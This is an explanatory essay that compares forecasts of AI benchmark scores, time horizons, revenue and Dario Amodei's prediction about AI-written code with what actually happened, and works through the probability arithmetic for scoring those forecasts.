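In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned professional forecasters, through the platform Hypermind, to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition maths problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
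| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, images altered to fool a model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The maths and exam results were both far outside the range the forecasters thought likely. This was partly because the platform limited how much uncertainty they could express. Eli Lifland, who took part, later guessed that without the limit there was a 40% chance his range would have covered the exam result, but a 90% chance that the maths result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid a group called Samotsvety for a maths forecast with no such limit. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

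The size of the error in the maths forecast depends heavily on one date. A model called Minerva set the 50.3% record on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on a single day. The forecasters expected a score just over 50% by then, and AI reached that level three years early.

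Steinhardt thought most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, but he had no recorded predictions from them to check. His evidence was his own reaction and an anecdote. When his group released the MATH problems, at least one person called them pointless because they were so far beyond what models could do.

In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for the following June, and they turned out well. The maths score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the exam score was at the 66th. Forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus were slightly better than his, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on the exam questions. Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, and when he checked them, he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement in maths but forgotten that larger models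 would also train on more data.

Steinhardt thought the experts had improved partly because they had put in more effort. In the first year, he had judged them by informal hallway conversations, but in the second they had given numbers and had a small financial incentive to be right. An expert who casually doubts that AI will soon do something may therefore be less surprised than the remark suggests if it does.

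### The olympiad and the scoring of forecasts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three years later, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for school students. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had assigned to this result and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

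| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| All four, if independent (arithmetic) | 0.2% | 0.003% |

One unlikely outcome is weak evidence of a bad forecast. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, so the superforecasters' probability for QuALITY could have been accurate even though AI reached that score.

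Several unlikely outcomes in the same direction are much stronger evidence than one. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening (0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201). But they weren't independent, since a better language model would raise all the scores. If they were as closely linked as possible, all four would happen whenever the least likely one did, which had a 2.3% chance, or 1 in 43. The right figure is between these two. For the experts, the same calculation gives a range from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 12.

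The superforecasters almost certainly expected slower progress than occurred, but the evidence that the experts did too is weaker. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva came within five points of 55% in the summer of 2022, and another model passed it by June 2023.

A general habit of expecting little change doesn't explain these misses, because the same tournament's forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

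Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple program that extended the existing trend.

### Closer forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores and several other figures for the end of 2025. The table's starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 where they set a record, because OpenAI announced them around the time of the survey.

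| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

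Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, though two of them only slightly. If each result were equally likely to fall above or below the median, four or more would fall above it 19% of the time. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the group consistently underestimated progress.

Forecasters expected the best model to gain about 16 points over o3 on the software repair benchmark, but it gained only 9. Some had argued that developers would work especially hard on this benchmark because they liked to feature it in their announcements. The forecasters underestimated the result most on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking skills might bring more scrutiny.

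These forecasters were readier than most to predict rapid progress, however, since half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Even so, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' help with chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

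The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. But even tripling that figure, in line with the fastest growth many respondents had assumed, gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters underestimated how much customers would spend, which is different from underestimating what models could do.

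### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and people from industry. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

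The 14% was a predicted score, not a probability, so it can't be used in the olympiad calculation. The miss was also only about three problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained just 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have been about two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right in about 5% of such tests (arithmetic). The experts probably underestimated progress, but the test was too small to tell by how much.

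Another reader found a different problem with a percentage in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Panel members had given a 28% chance that a slow-progress scenario would match reality better than the alternatives on offer, but the summary described this as a 28% chance of the scenario itself. The institute agreed to correct the wording. The difference matters for scoring because a scenario can be the closest match and still be wrong in many details.

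The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon for software tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon might finish in minutes a task that takes a person three hours.

In its spring 2026 survey, the panel predicted the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

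On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast but not the experts' or superforecasters'. A horizon 10% longer would exceed the experts' median, and one 13% longer would exceed the superforecasters' (our calculation), with more than seven months of the year left. The survey stayed open until May 11, so a few people may have answered after seeing METR's result.

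Forecasts about broader tasks have had more mixed results. In January 2026, a blogger gave AI about an 80% chance of succeeding at each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance at each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades these forecasts as of August 13.

| Task | Chance given in January | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad | 80% | Done, with several perfect scores |
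| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Make a simple two-hour story game from one paragraph | 80% | Probably possible |
| Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but close |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Write a paper fit for a top maths or computer science journal | 20% | Disputed |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |

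AI had not done the other three harder tasks either. People disagreed about the journal paper task because AI had answered more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several doubted that it could explain the work well enough to publish.

The blogger concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but a count of the successes doesn't clearly support that. The ten forecasts imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if successes came at a steady pace. There were between two and five, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. The case for faster progress rests more on how far AI had come in mathematics, and on the blogger's forecast for METR's 50% time horizon, which already looked too low by early March.

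Forecasts about later years can't be scored until the predicted event happens or its date passes, though people often treat a revised forecast as a result. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI rapidly automating AI research, and the group behind it regularly updates its predictions. One milestone it forecasts is an AI so useful for coding that the leading developer would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's expected dates had moved slightly earlier. The change reflects how the group read the latest evidence and doesn't show whether its forecasts were accurate.

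The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of having happened from the date the model gives when every input is set to its middle value. The two dates can differ significantly, so comparing one with the other may make it seem that forecasters changed their minds when they didn't.

### Amodei's forecast about code

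The best-known recent forecast by a developer predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

He didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) used a reading favorable to his forecast and checked only Anthropic's code. It counted merged code, which is code that engineers have accepted into a shared codebase.

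| Date | Share of Anthropic's merged code written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | 90%, the forecast at its latest date | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research's estimate |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |

Anthropic's figures come from its *When AI builds itself* (2026). Fourteen months after Amodei's forecast, the company still claimed only "more than 80%". But he was right that the share would rise enormously, and a forecast of little change would have been much further off.

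Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether AI now wrote 90% of all the company's code, he replied that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. It said the share might be close to 90% if it also included scripts that people run once and throw away, but few listeners would have understood the forecast that way.

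The later claims also depend on what is counted. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said that AI wrote all his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*). He was describing his own work, and four months later Anthropic's own figure was well short of 100%.

Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's words as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing. A forecaster who gave a miss an 80% chance would have assigned it 2.3 times as much probability as Amodei did (0.80 ÷ 0.35). Forecasters often measure such a lead in bits, where each doubling is one bit, so this forecaster would be about 1.2 bits ahead. Redwood Research estimated its own lead at a little over one bit. Amodei's forecast was probably wrong, but a single error this small is weak evidence about his judgement.

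Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would not have shown how much faster engineers work, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this measures the amount of code, not its usefulness.

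In a METR trial with AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers expected AI to speed up their work, but they worked more slowly with it. Critics doubted that the result would hold in ordinary work, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

### What developers expected of their own models

Developers rarely publish forecasts about their own models, and OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's coding scores are still the clearest example. Most of the forecasts that missed came from outsiders, so they show that AI surprised outsiders more than it surprised developers.

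Developers' recollections can't fill this gap. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that over three years the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a wide margin for that period. He also said he didn't know whether he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", which suggests some surprise at where progress had been fastest. In his March 2025 talk, he had similarly said that he and his colleagues had correctly predicted the overall trend, but that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it.

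Amodei made a much larger forecast in the same talk. He was 70 to 80% confident that within two to four years, so by March 2029 at the latest, AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AI had met a comparable but differently worded standard. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance of its happening by 2039. That implies about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), ten years after Amodei's last date. The two forecasts are so far apart that the result in 2029 will be strong evidence against one of them, provided that people can agree on whether AI has met the test.
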